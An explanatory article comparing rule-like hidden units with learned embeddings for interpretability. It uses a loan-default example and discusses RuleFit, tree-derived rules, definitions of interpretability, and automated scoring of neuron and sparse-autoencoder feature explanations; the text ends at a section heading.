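# Are rule-like hidden units more interpretable than learned embeddings?

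## The claim and the two kinds of hidden unit

Many machine-learning models first compute a set of internal features from the data about a case, then combine those features into a prediction. In some models each feature is a logical condition that is either true or false of the case, while in others it is a weighted mixture of many pieces of data. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, which tries to build models whose workings people can follow, often claim that people understand the logical features more easily. The claim matters most where someone has to justify or contest a decision, as in lending or medicine, because there it can determine which kind of model an organisation uses.

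### A lender's data

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. For each past borrower, it has three numbers, called input variables: monthly income, savings, and number of missed payments. It also knows whether each borrower repaid. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions fit the past cases as closely as possible. The lender can then use the model on new applicants.

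The simplest such model is linear. It multiplies each input variable by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Neural networks introduction*, present a neural network as a linear model in which training also fits some of the transformations applied to the inputs before the final sum. Each small computation that takes some inputs and produces an output is a unit. A unit before the final output is called hidden because its value doesn't correspond to anything observed in the data. The lender's records, for example, have a column for savings but none for the value of a hidden unit.

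A linear output layer then multiplies each hidden unit's value by a weight and adds up the results, as the linear model did with the input variables. For a yes-or-no outcome, the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total z into a probability. Logical conditions and weighted mixtures can both feed this output layer, so two models may have the same last step and differ only in what their hidden units compute.

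### A rule-like unit

Here is a hidden unit of the logical kind for the lender:

missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000

The unit has the value 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Several conditions joined by AND form a conjunction, and a hidden unit that switches on exactly when a stated condition of this sort holds is a rule-like unit. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, write such a unit as a product:

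r(x) = I(missed payments > 2) × I(savings < 1,000)

where I(·) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A single false condition therefore makes the whole product zero. Income does not appear in the product, so the unit's value is the same for a rich applicant and a poor one. Friedman and Popescu's own example has three conditions: the person is at least 18 and under 34, is single or living with an unmarried partner, and rents a home. When that unit is on, the odds that the person goes to bars and night clubs rise.

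Such units are easy to get from a decision tree, which is a series of yes/no tests that each send a case down one of two branches. The lender's tree might first test whether the applicant has missed more than two payments. Applicants who have not reach an end point, or leaf, with the prediction "will repay". The rest are tested on whether their savings are below 1,000, and each answer leads to its own leaf. An applicant reaches the riskiest leaf only by missing more than two payments and having savings below 1,000, which is the conjunction above. Every tree path, the sequence of tests from the top of the tree (the root) down to some node, is a conjunction in this way. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, therefore treat a decision tree as a special case of a rule set, one in which every case satisfies exactly one root-to-leaf rule.

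Now add an output layer. Let the lender's model have a second rule-like unit, "income ≥ 3,000 AND missed payments = 0", and let the layer compute

z = −2.0 + 1.6 × (first unit) − 0.9 × (second unit)

With both units off, z is −2.0 and the predicted probability of default is about 12%. An applicant with three missed payments and savings of 600 switches the first unit on, which raises z to −0.4 and the probability to about 40%. A loan officer could briefly explain the increase to the applicant by citing the missed payments and the savings.

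Credit scoring already uses something close to this. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression (a linear model followed by the logistic function) and gave interpretability as a reason. The inputs included yes/no variables for whether a person's debt ratio or number of late payments falls in a given range. Each of these variables is a single condition, whereas a rule-like hidden unit usually joins several conditions chosen by the training procedure.

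### An embedding unit

The other kind of hidden unit uses everything at once. With income and savings in thousands, one for the lender could be

h(x) = σ(0.9 × missed payments − 0.7 × savings − 0.4 × income + 0.2)

Missed payments push the value up, and money pushes it down. The applicant with three missed payments, savings of 600 and an income of 2,400 gets a total of 2.7 − 0.42 − 0.96 + 0.2 = 1.52, which the logistic function turns into 0.82. So do two rather different people:

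| Applicant | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Rule-like unit | Embedding unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 600 | 3 | 1 | 0.82 |
| B | 1,350 | 1,200 | 3 | 0 | 0.82 |
| C | 1,200 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |

In a weighted sum, a better figure on one variable makes up for a worse one on another, so the value 0.82 does not show whether an applicant has missed many payments or is just short of money. A value of 1 from the rule-like unit means that both of its conditions are true.

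The two units differ less in interpretability than the table makes it look. The formula for h is as explicit as the rule, and with three inputs, most people could describe it as roughly a measure of financial strain. It also keeps information that the rule discards. The rule-like unit does not distinguish three missed payments from nine, and it flips when savings go from 999 to 1,000, a change that barely moves h. A unit like h becomes hard to interpret when it mixes three hundred variables instead of three, or when its inputs are themselves the outputs of other mixtures.

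A model normally has many such units, and the list of their values for one applicant is that applicant's learned embedding. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, distinguishes this list from the weights that produce it. The weights are fixed once training ends and are the same for everyone, while the embedding depends on the input. One way to choose the weights is principal component analysis (PCA), which picks weighted sums that capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Another is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. The MIT chapter notes that if both halves of the autoencoder are linear, PCA gives the best solution. Neither method needs repayment records, but a deep network trained on repayment uses them. Its layers are stacked, so units in a later layer combine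 units that are already mixtures.

### Where the claim comes from

Rules were considered interpretable well before anyone put them inside neural networks. Friedman and Popescu wrote in 2008 that "because of its simple form, each rule is easy to understand", and named interpretation as the main advantage of their method. A broad survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), calls rule learners "clearly transparent" and points to their natural relation to human behaviour. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) calls rules interpretable because an if-then rule gives a reason for each recommendation it produces. Siala and colleagues write that rule-based models "epitomize interpretable models", though they go on to look for defects in them. Such statements appear mostly as background, where a paper introduces rule-based models or justifies choosing one. They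 report a shared opinion that Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019), call conventional wisdom and think their colleagues take too much for granted.

Embeddings have long been criticized as hard to interpret. *Solving Large-Scale Sparse PCA to Certifiable (Near) Optimality* (2020) describes a common criticism of principal components, that each one combines all the original variables, and *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) cites a 1967 paper for the same complaint. The usual remedy is sparse PCA, which keeps the weighted sum but lets only a few variables into it. If that is enough to make a component readable, then the problem was the number of variables, not that they were added instead of joined with AND. A fair test of rule-like units would have to separate the number of variables from the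 way they are combined, since a rule with two conditions has an obvious advantage over a sum with two hundred terms.

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) are harsher about deep networks, writing in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* that what traditional networks learn "cannot be inspected, verified or extracted". Their alternative belongs to a line of work going back to the early 1990s, in which each neuron computes an AND or an OR instead of a weighted sum. They find this somewhat ironic, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts justified the first artificial neurons in 1943 by showing that they could model networks of ANDs and ORs.

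In these logical networks, hidden units take on the reputation of rules for being interpretable. In a classical rule list, the rules are the whole model, and a person reads them from top to bottom. In a network such as the Rule-based Representation Learner, introduced by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, the rules are hidden units, and a linear output layer combines them in a weighted sum. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) build a recent network on a similar plan in *TT-Sparse*. Each of its hidden units takes a small number of inputs and converts exactly into a logical formula. The researchers have a stake in the method because they are affiliated with a company that deploys it commercially, but they are careful about what the conversion achieves, writing that "interpretability does not guarantee human understandability."

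Some networks promoted as providing rules have no rule-like units. *XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) starts from an ordinary deep network and uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite its hidden values as a longer list of features, with few active at a time. For each feature, it then fits a short rule to the training cases that activate the feature most strongly. The rule only describes the feature, which is still a mixture computed from other mixtures and can be active where the rule is false. This mismatch cannot occur in a rule-like unit, because the unit computes the rule itself.

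### Five premises

The claim that rule-like units are more interpretable combines five premises, and different evidence would count against each. Someone could accept the claim for a single unit but deny it for a model with five hundred of them, or accept it for models in general but doubt that this interpretability helps any loan officer.

1. *A person can read a rule-like unit from its definition.* Anyone who sees "missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000" should know when the unit is on, without running the model or studying examples. It would count against this premise if the printed rules differed from what the units compute, or if typical rules were too long to hold in mind. Idle conditions would count against it too. Siala and colleagues call a condition redundant when deleting it leaves the behaviour of the rule set unchanged. If the lender's rule also required that the applicant "has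 had a loan before", and nobody can miss a payment without one, the extra condition would do nothing, and a reader who took it for part of the reason would be wrong.

2. *A person cannot read an embedding unit as well.* This is a comparison, so it can fail even if embedding units are hard going. The evidence against it would be short descriptions of principal components, autoencoder codes or deep units that match what those units compute about as closely as a rule matches a rule-like unit. A plausible label is too little, since people can find a name for almost anything. The premise would also shrink if the difference disappeared once both kinds of unit used the same number of input variables.

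3. *Readable units make a readable model.* The lender's two-unit model is easy to follow, but real models may have hundreds of rules, several of them on for the same applicant and pulling the prediction in opposite directions. Lipton denies that rule-based systems are interpretable by nature, and argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The output weights are a further worry. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. Weights on rules that share conditions could shift in the same way. The premise fails if people can explain each unit of a model and still cannot say how the model reaches its predictions.

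4. *People perform better with such models.* Here the evidence has to come from people doing something: working out what the model will predict for an applicant, catching it in a mistake, or making better loans with its help. If people given rule-like units were no more accurate at these tasks than people given embeddings, the premise would be in trouble, even if they said they liked the rules more. Gains in speed that came with extra errors would be weak support at best.

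5. *The gain survives at equal accuracy, on retraining, and whatever the input variables are.* A rule-based model might be easy to read only because it is too simple to predict well, in which case the advantage would vanish once its designers added enough rules to match an embedding model. Retraining is a separate hazard. If the lender refits its model next quarter on slightly different borrowers and gets a new set of rules with the same accuracy, it becomes hard to say that the old rules explained why people default. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) lists this kind of instability as a typical weakness of rule-based models. Finally, a rule borrows its meaning from the variables in it. Lipton observes that reading a model part by part requires inputs that people can interpret one at a time, which excludes some models with anonymous or heavily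 engineered variables. "Savings below 1,000" means something to a loan officer. "Pixel 4,017 above 0.3 AND pixel 212 below 0.1" has the same logical form and would tell a radiologist nothing.

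## What "interpretable" means for a learned feature and how each meaning is measured

Lipton reviewed the machine-learning literature in 2016 and found that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word, and that those that did explain it referred to different properties. Lipton recommends defining the term before claiming that a model is interpretable. At least five definitions are in use for hidden units, and a unit can meet one without meeting another.

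### Five meanings

A unit has *a short definition in the inputs* if someone can state its value exactly using only a few input variables. The lender's rule "missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000" is one example. The lender's embedding unit also has a short definition, consisting of three weights and a constant. Most units in a deep network don't, because defining them in terms of the inputs would require including every layer below them.

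A unit's activation is its value for a particular case. A unit has *activations that words can describe* if some phrase picks out the cases that switch it on. Suppose a unit in an image network is on for photographs of pets and off for all others. The word "pets" describes its activations perfectly but doesn't explain how the network recognizes pets from pixels.

*Simulatability* is whether a person can work out the output for a given input in reasonable time. Lipton's version requires the person to step through every calculation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes a looser test called forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the output. Someone who knows that a unit responds to pets can pass this test by checking whether a photograph shows a pet, without doing the network's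 arithmetic.

*Faithfulness* is how closely a description matches what the unit computes. The printed rule is a completely faithful description of a rule-like unit. "Financial strain" is a less faithful description of the lender's embedding unit, because it often isn't enough to determine which of two applicants has the higher value. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, add that a description can be right about what activates a unit but wrong about how the model uses it. For instance, a unit may respond to years, but the model may not use it to complete "The year after 2023 is". They test this by giving the unit the value it takes on a different input and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

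*Plausibility* is whether a reader finds the description convincing. A description can be plausible without being faithful. Lipton gives the example of college admissions, where attributing decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A method tuned to satisfy its readers could produce the same kind of explanation.

### One unit or the whole model

Some of these meanings apply to a single unit and others to the model that contains it. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Simulatability concerns the entire model. Decomposability concerns its parts and requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to the description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove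 that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but in 2016 nobody could offer a comparable guarantee for deep networks.

A model can count as interpretable under any of Lipton's three notions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen methods that are all called interpretable. It classes decision trees as simulatable, logistic regression as decomposable, and the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer from the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent. Only decomposability comes close to unit-level readability, which is how well a person can say what one hidden unit responds to.

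Model-level readability requires more than interpretable features. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, distinguish explaining a model from simulating it. An explanation may only list interpretable features, whereas a simulation also needs the procedure that turns them into an output. In the lender's model, that procedure is the output layer. A loan officer who knows both rules but not their weights, 1.6 and −0.9, can tell which rules an applicant satisfies but not how much the predicted risk changes.

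Lipton notes that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of a path through it. A balanced tree with a thousand leaves needs only about ten tests per applicant, so a person could compute any one prediction quickly without grasping the whole tree. If every rule in a set has to be checked, the work for each prediction grows with the number of rules. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that even when the rules are simple, nobody could calculate the model's decision by thought alone if there were a very large number of them.

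### Four hard cases

The differences between the definitions show up most clearly in units that satisfy some and fail others.

| Hidden unit | Short definition in the inputs? | Can words describe when it is on? | Can a person compute it by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of 40 conditions | No | Depends on the conditions | Yes, slowly |
| Conjunction of two pixel thresholds | Yes | No | Yes |
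| Two-condition rule chosen at random | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unit that is on exactly for pets | No | Yes | No |

A person can evaluate a unit that requires forty conditions to be true by going down the list and stopping at the first false one, but is unlikely to keep the whole list in mind. If each condition requires a different blood test to be in its normal range, the phrase "all blood results normal" can replace the list. If the conditions are unrelated, there may be no such summary, and a value of 0 shows only that at least one of them failed.

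**Pixel thresholds.** The earlier rule about two pixels is short, exact and easy to evaluate, but it means nothing to a radiologist. Doshi-Velez and Kim would attribute this to its *cognitive chunks*, their term for the basic units of an explanation. A chunk can be a raw feature, or a derived one that means something to the reader, such as "chair" for a collection of pixels. Joining raw-pixel chunks with AND does not make them meaningful.

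Suppose we pick two variables and two cut-offs at random and get a unit that is on when "income > 1,900 AND savings < 7,400". Any loan officer can read this rule, but it doesn't help the lender if applicants default equally often whether the unit is on or off. So a model full of readable units may have learned very little. Researchers have raised a similar worry about sparse autoencoders, which can produce describable features even from networks with random weights.

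The pets unit is the reverse of the pixel rule. Its definition is too long to fit on a page, but the word "pets" is enough to predict its value for almost any photograph. Someone who wants to know what the unit responds to will call it interpretable, but someone who has to verify the calculation, perhaps because it might give the wrong value for an unusual photograph, will not.

Each of these four units has a completely faithful description, so faithfulness does not distinguish them. The description is the written rule for the first three and the word "pets" for the last. Much of the disagreement about rules and embeddings is about which of these descriptions a reader should accept.

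### Counting rules and conditions

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort ways of measuring interpretability into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the model's help. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a simpler task that members of the public can do. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and computes a proxy for interpretability from the model itself.

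The number of rules and the number of conditions per rule are proxies for interpretability. They are quick to compute, repeatable and easy to minimise during training. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, in this case by showing that readers cope better with shorter rules of the kind in question. Counting also cannot distinguish the lender's useful rule from two of the hard cases, the pixel rule and the random rule, because all three have two conditions.

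Counts are of little help in comparing interpretability across different kinds of model. Billa and colleagues ran their sixteen methods on 216 real-world datasets, using sparsity (how few variables a model uses) as the proxy for linear models and tree size for trees. They concluded that interpretability can't be compared directly across such different classes in a consistent and objective way, so they compared the methods primarily on predictive performance. Doshi-Velez and Kim had raised much the same problem in 2017, asking how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases). A prototype can hold far more information than a feature, so the number of prototypes in one model isn't comparable to the number of features in another.

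The alternative is to ask people questions that have right answers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability by how often participants correctly answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. It measured decomposability by how often they correctly answered questions about how the formula behaves when one of its variables moves within an interval. Neither property has a standard protocol, and an earlier study instead measured how far people's estimates of a linear model's output were from the true value. Results depend on the questions and the time allowed, but the same questions can be asked about a rule and a weighted sum.

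### Looking at pictures and word lists

Two studies that report more interpretable hidden units show how much such findings depend on the measure of interpretability. Neither study tested rule-like units, although the second has "tree" in its title.

In *Node-By-Node Greedy Deep Learning for Interpretable Features*, Wu and Magdon-Ismail (2016) trained a network one unit at a time, fitting each unit to part of the data and freezing its weights before moving on to the next. The standard method at the time trained all the units in a layer together. They suspected that this lets several features get mixed within one unit, because other units can compensate for the mixing. They tested their method on images of handwritten digits and drew the weights of nine first-layer units as small pictures. Only the pictures from their method looked like digits. When both methods were trained without labels,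 their accuracy on new images was about the same, at 93.1% against 93.3%.

The researchers' evidence for interpretability is their own "simple visual inspection" of those pictures, in which they found recognisable digits. They report no test in which other people judged the units without knowing which method produced them. A picture of the weights is also weak evidence about activations, since a unit whose weights resemble a 3 may respond nearly as strongly to an 8. These units are weighted sums of pixels passed through a smooth function, so they belong on the embedding side of the comparison. Wu and Magdon-Ismail even describe the features from ordinary principal component analysis as comparable to theirs. The two-pixel rule would do very badly on visual inspection, because its picture would be two dots.

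Chen, Li and Zhang (2018), in *Learning Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks via Tree Skeleton Expansion*, replaced the eye with a number. Their "tree" has nothing to do with decision trees. It is a hierarchy that groups strongly correlated variables under shared hidden ones, and it determines which connections the network gets. Each unit in the core of the network takes a weighted sum of only 5% of the units in the layer below. To score a unit on text, they find the ten words whose presence correlates most strongly with its value. Each word has a vector v from word2vec, a system that places words with similar uses close together, and the score is the average similarity over all 45 pairs of words:

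score = (1/45) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over pairs i < j

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A model's score is the average over its top-layer units.

| Dataset | Tree-skeleton network | Standard network | Standard network with weak connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.163 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| DBPedia | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
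| Yahoo Answers | 0.173 | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| AG's News | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.056 |

The tree-skeleton network scored higher on three datasets and lower on the fourth. Its lead is large relative to the differences between datasets only on Yelp, and Chen and colleagues do not show how large a gain in the score must be for a reader to notice it. The score measures whether a unit's top words belong together. It does not test whether the unit is on when those words appear or off when they are absent. A rule-like unit defined as "contains 'refund' AND contains 'violin'" would probably score badly because its words are unrelated, although anyone could state exactly when it is on.

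### Automated scores

Language models made it possible to test descriptions against activations on a large scale. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented a method for describing the neurons (individual units) of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scoring the descriptions. GPT-4 reads text on which a neuron is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each point in other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI ran this on all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

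High scores did not guarantee faithful descriptions. Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. When a description implied that its neuron should be active, the neuron was active 64% of the time (precision). The descriptions covered 50% of the cases where the neurons were active (recall). Tests of the neurons' effect on the model's output found little or no evidence that they played the roles described.

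Sampling is part of the reason. The original score used ten text excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and a description that reads "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the score will drop only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. With "2001" in one excerpt per thousand, the error leaves the score unchanged about 99.5% of the time.

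A later version is simpler and has become common for sparse autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, include it in their set of benchmarks. One language model writes a description of a feature from examples, then receives fresh excerpts and picks those on which it expects the feature to be active. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the formula:

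score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ], summed over the M excerpts

Here yₘ is 1 if the feature is active on excerpt m and 0 if not, ŷₘ is the language model's guess, and 1[·] is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The score is the share of correct guesses. In SAEBench, M is 14: ten random excerpts, two with the strongest activations, and two drawn from the other activating excerpts, favoring stronger ones.

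Suppose a feature described as "mentions of unpaid debt" is active on four of the fourteen excerpts. The language model picks five excerpts, three of them correctly. It also correctly leaves out eight of the ten inactive excerpts, so it makes 3 + 8 = 11 correct guesses and scores 11/14, or 0.79. That is only one more correct guess than a language model would make by always answering "none", which would score 10/14, or 0.71, without any description.

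Other formulas give lower scores. In the same example, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. *Intersection over union* (IoU), which divides the number of correctly chosen excerpts by the number that are chosen or active, is 3/6, or 0.5. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with a neuron that is active only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" gets perfect recall because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, and "dog" gets perfect precision because it covers only pictures that do. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU, which requires both.

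They turned this idea into two tests of the scores. One deletes half of a correct description's positive labels at random, making it too narrow, and the other adds false labels, making it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 scores they examined passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds). Plain accuracy, the SAEBench formula, failed. For example, if a rare feature is active on 10 of 10,000 excerpts, a description that covers only five of those 10 is still 99.95% accurate. Mixing top and random excerpts, as OpenAI did, also failed.

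Despite these findings, papers still measure interpretability in different ways. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses the share of correct guesses for features of a newer type of language model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an "interpretability score" for which a language model reads the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly and rates the feature against a written rubric. Two papers can therefore report scores that share a name but not a scale. *SAEExplainer* (2026) comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Besides checking what activates a feature, it amplifies the feature while the model writes, and a second language model has to identify the resulting text among three sets using only the feature's description.

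*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests interpretability without using descriptions of the features. People see five excerpts and try to pick the one that does not activate the feature. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Across 56 features, people averaged 65%, rising to 78% when the activating excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored below 30% on about one feature in seven. A high score shows that people can see a pattern in the activations, though they might not be able to describe it.

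A feature that is easy to describe may not be useful. Wang, Hu and their co-workers trained 90 sparse autoencoders and compared their automated scores with how well their features could steer a language model's writing towards a chosen topic. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in roughly 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the higher score was also better at steering. The relationship disappeared among features selected for strong steering.

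### Why the scores do not compare rules with embeddings

The automated score is a poor common scale, even though every hidden unit has activations to predict. The obvious description of a rule-like unit is its definition. Anyone who applies "missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000" correctly will predict the unit's value for every applicant, so ŷₘ = yₘ throughout and the score is 1. The pixel rule and the random one also score 1. These scores follow from how the units are constructed and would be the same if the model had learned nothing.

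An embedding unit can also score 1 if its description is its exact formula. Anyone with a calculator and the formula for the lender's unit h can predict exactly when h is above 0.5. Researchers rarely allow this for deep networks because the formula would be enormous, so they ask for a short phrase instead. A rule's score of 1 from its definition and a deep unit's score of 0.8 from a phrase therefore come from different tests.

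One remedy is to withhold the definition from both. A person or language model would see only examples of applicants with each unit's value, write a description of at most, say, fifteen words, and then use it to predict the unit's value for new applicants, scored by IoU. The rule-like unit could well score lower on this test, because someone who sees only a handful of examples might write "applicants in financial trouble", which is too broad. But the test ignores the exact definition that the rule provides. An exact definition also settles boundary cases. "Savings < 1,000" clearly excludes an applicant with exactly 1,000, whereas Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations".

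The other remedy is to give readers the natural explanation for each kind of unit, a rule for a rule-like unit and weights or a phrase for a learned embedding, and measure how well they do on the same task. If loan officers see the same applicants under the same time limit and predict the model's decisions, their error rates can be compared even when the explanations can't.

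## Units taken from tree paths and tree ensembles

Searching directly for the best conjunctions means trying combinations of variables and cut-offs, which is generally infeasible with more than a few variables. Friedman and Popescu instead grow decision trees, for which fast algorithms exist, and turn the trees' paths into hidden units. Other methods also start from trees but produce a short list of rules or a single tree.

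### From one tree to six units

Suppose the lender's tree has four leaves. The root tests whether an applicant has missed more than two payments. If so, the tree next tests whether their savings are below 1,000. If not, it tests whether their income is below 1,500.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) defines a condition for each node in a tree as a conjunction. The root's condition is "true". If a node has condition C and applies test T, its "yes" child has the condition C AND T, and its "no" child has C AND NOT T. In the lender's tree, the condition for the riskiest leaf is the lender's original rule-like unit, I(missed payments > 2) × I(savings < 1,000).

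The tree has seven nodes. The root's condition is true of everyone, so it is useless for prediction, but each of the other six nodes gives a rule. The table shows the values of these six rules for applicants A, B and C, who all scored 0.82 on the lender's embedding unit.

| Rule | Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | missed payments ≤ 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₂ | missed payments > 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
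| r₃ | missed payments ≤ 2 AND income < 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₄ | missed payments ≤ 2 AND income ≥ 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r₅ | missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r₆ | missed payments > 2 AND savings ≥ 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rules r₁ and r₂ come from the middle of the tree. Keeping them lets a model account for missed payments with one short rule instead of the two longer ones it would need with only the leaves.

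The six units carry less information than their number suggests, because the tree separates applicants into only four groups. Whenever r₂ is on, exactly one of r₅ and r₆ is on, so r₂ = r₅ + r₆. In a weighted sum, adding 0.5 to the weight on r₂ and subtracting 0.5 from each of the weights on r₅ and r₆ therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Many sets of weights fit the data equally well, so the data alone can't determine which set a reader sees.

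### RuleFit

Friedman and Popescu's method, RuleFit, applies this conversion to hundreds of trees and then discards most of the rules.

RuleFit begins by growing an ensemble of trees that predict jointly. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the cases and adjusts only slightly for what the earlier trees already predict. The trees vary randomly in size because a tree's size limits how many conditions its rules can have. A tree with L leaves can give rules with up to L − 1 conditions, so a tree with two leaves gives only single-condition rules. If savings matter only for people who have missed payments, the ensemble needs some rules that contain both savings and missed payments.

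RuleFit then collects a rule from every node except the roots. A tree with t leaves has t − 1 nodes that split, which makes 2t − 1 nodes in all and 2(t − 1) without the root. The number of candidate rules from M trees is

K = Σ 2(tₘ − 1), summed over the trees m = 1, …, M

With 100 trees of four leaves each, the number of candidates is K = 100 × 2 × 3 = 600. In their accuracy tests, Friedman and Popescu used up to 500 trees with six leaves each, which gave 5,000 candidates.

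The last step fits a linear model on top of the rules:

F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₖ rₖ(x)

The weights are the ones that minimise

Σ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ Σ |aₖ|

where the first sum runs over the training cases and L measures how far the prediction for case i is from the outcome yᵢ. The second sum is an L1 penalty, also known as the lasso. Each unit of weight costs λ, including the first, so a rule's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the prediction errors by more than it adds to the penalty. Raising λ removes more rules, and RuleFit picks the value that gives the lowest estimated error on data outside the fit. Friedman and Popescu report that 80% to 90% of the weights generally end up at zero. The lender's 600 candidates might shrink to somewhere between 60 and 120 rules.

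The penalty also discourages rules that hold for very few cases. A rule that is true of 1% of borrowers needs a large weight to make much difference to the overall fit, and the penalty increases with the size of the weight.

Rules represent straight lines poorly because each one adds a single step. If the risk of default falls steadily as income rises, a model made only of rules needs many income cut-offs to approximate the slope. Friedman and Popescu therefore add the original variables to the sum, under the same penalty. The fitted model usually contains both rule-like units and linear terms.

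Their example with real data predicts median house prices in 506 neighbourhoods around Boston. About 2,000 candidate rules and 13 linear terms came down to 215 terms with nonzero weights. These are five of the nine most important:

| Term | Weight, in $1,000s | Share of neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of "lower status" residents (linear) | −0.40 per point | – |
| Distance to jobs < 1.40 AND pupils per teacher > 17.9 AND "lower status" < 10.5% | +10.1 | 1% |
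| Rooms > 6.62 AND nitric oxide < 0.67 | +2.26 | 23% |
| Distance to jobs > 1.30 AND pupils per teacher > 19.4 | −1.40 | 41% |
| Rooms > 6.64 AND nitric oxide < 0.67 | +1.30 | 21% |

The most important term by a wide margin is linear. A term's importance is the size of its weight multiplied by how much the term varies across the data. For a rule that holds in a share s of cases, this is |a| × √(s(1 − s)). The rule with a weight of $10,100 covers only five neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill, so it is about as important as the rule with a weight of $2,260, which covers nearly a quarter of all neighbourhoods.

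*Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) reports that the package produced more accurate models with fewer terms than the original 2008 program on four benchmark datasets.

### The same units without the reading

Facebook used almost the same units to predict which adverts people would click. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a model that combines boosted decision trees with logistic regression. In boosting, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) explains how the trees provide inputs to the regression. A case that ends up in node 4 of the first tree, node 7 of the second and node 6 of the third gets the new inputs 1:4, 2:7 and 3:6. Each label stands for a yes/no variable that is 1 only for cases that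 reach that node.

Such a variable is the indicator of a tree path, so RuleFit would compute the same variable for the same leaf. With 100 four-leaf trees, there would be 400 of these variables, and exactly 100 would be on for any case. The Facebook team used them to improve accuracy, and the combined model beat either of its parts by more than 3%. Anyone could look up the conjunction behind "2:7", but the system doesn't need this to make its predictions.

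RuleFit's advantage for a reader therefore comes more from limiting the length and number of its rules than from their form. It keeps the shorter rules from the middle of each tree, favours small trees, and removes most of the candidates. Even so, the full Boston model has 215 terms to read.

### Selecting and pruning rules from a forest

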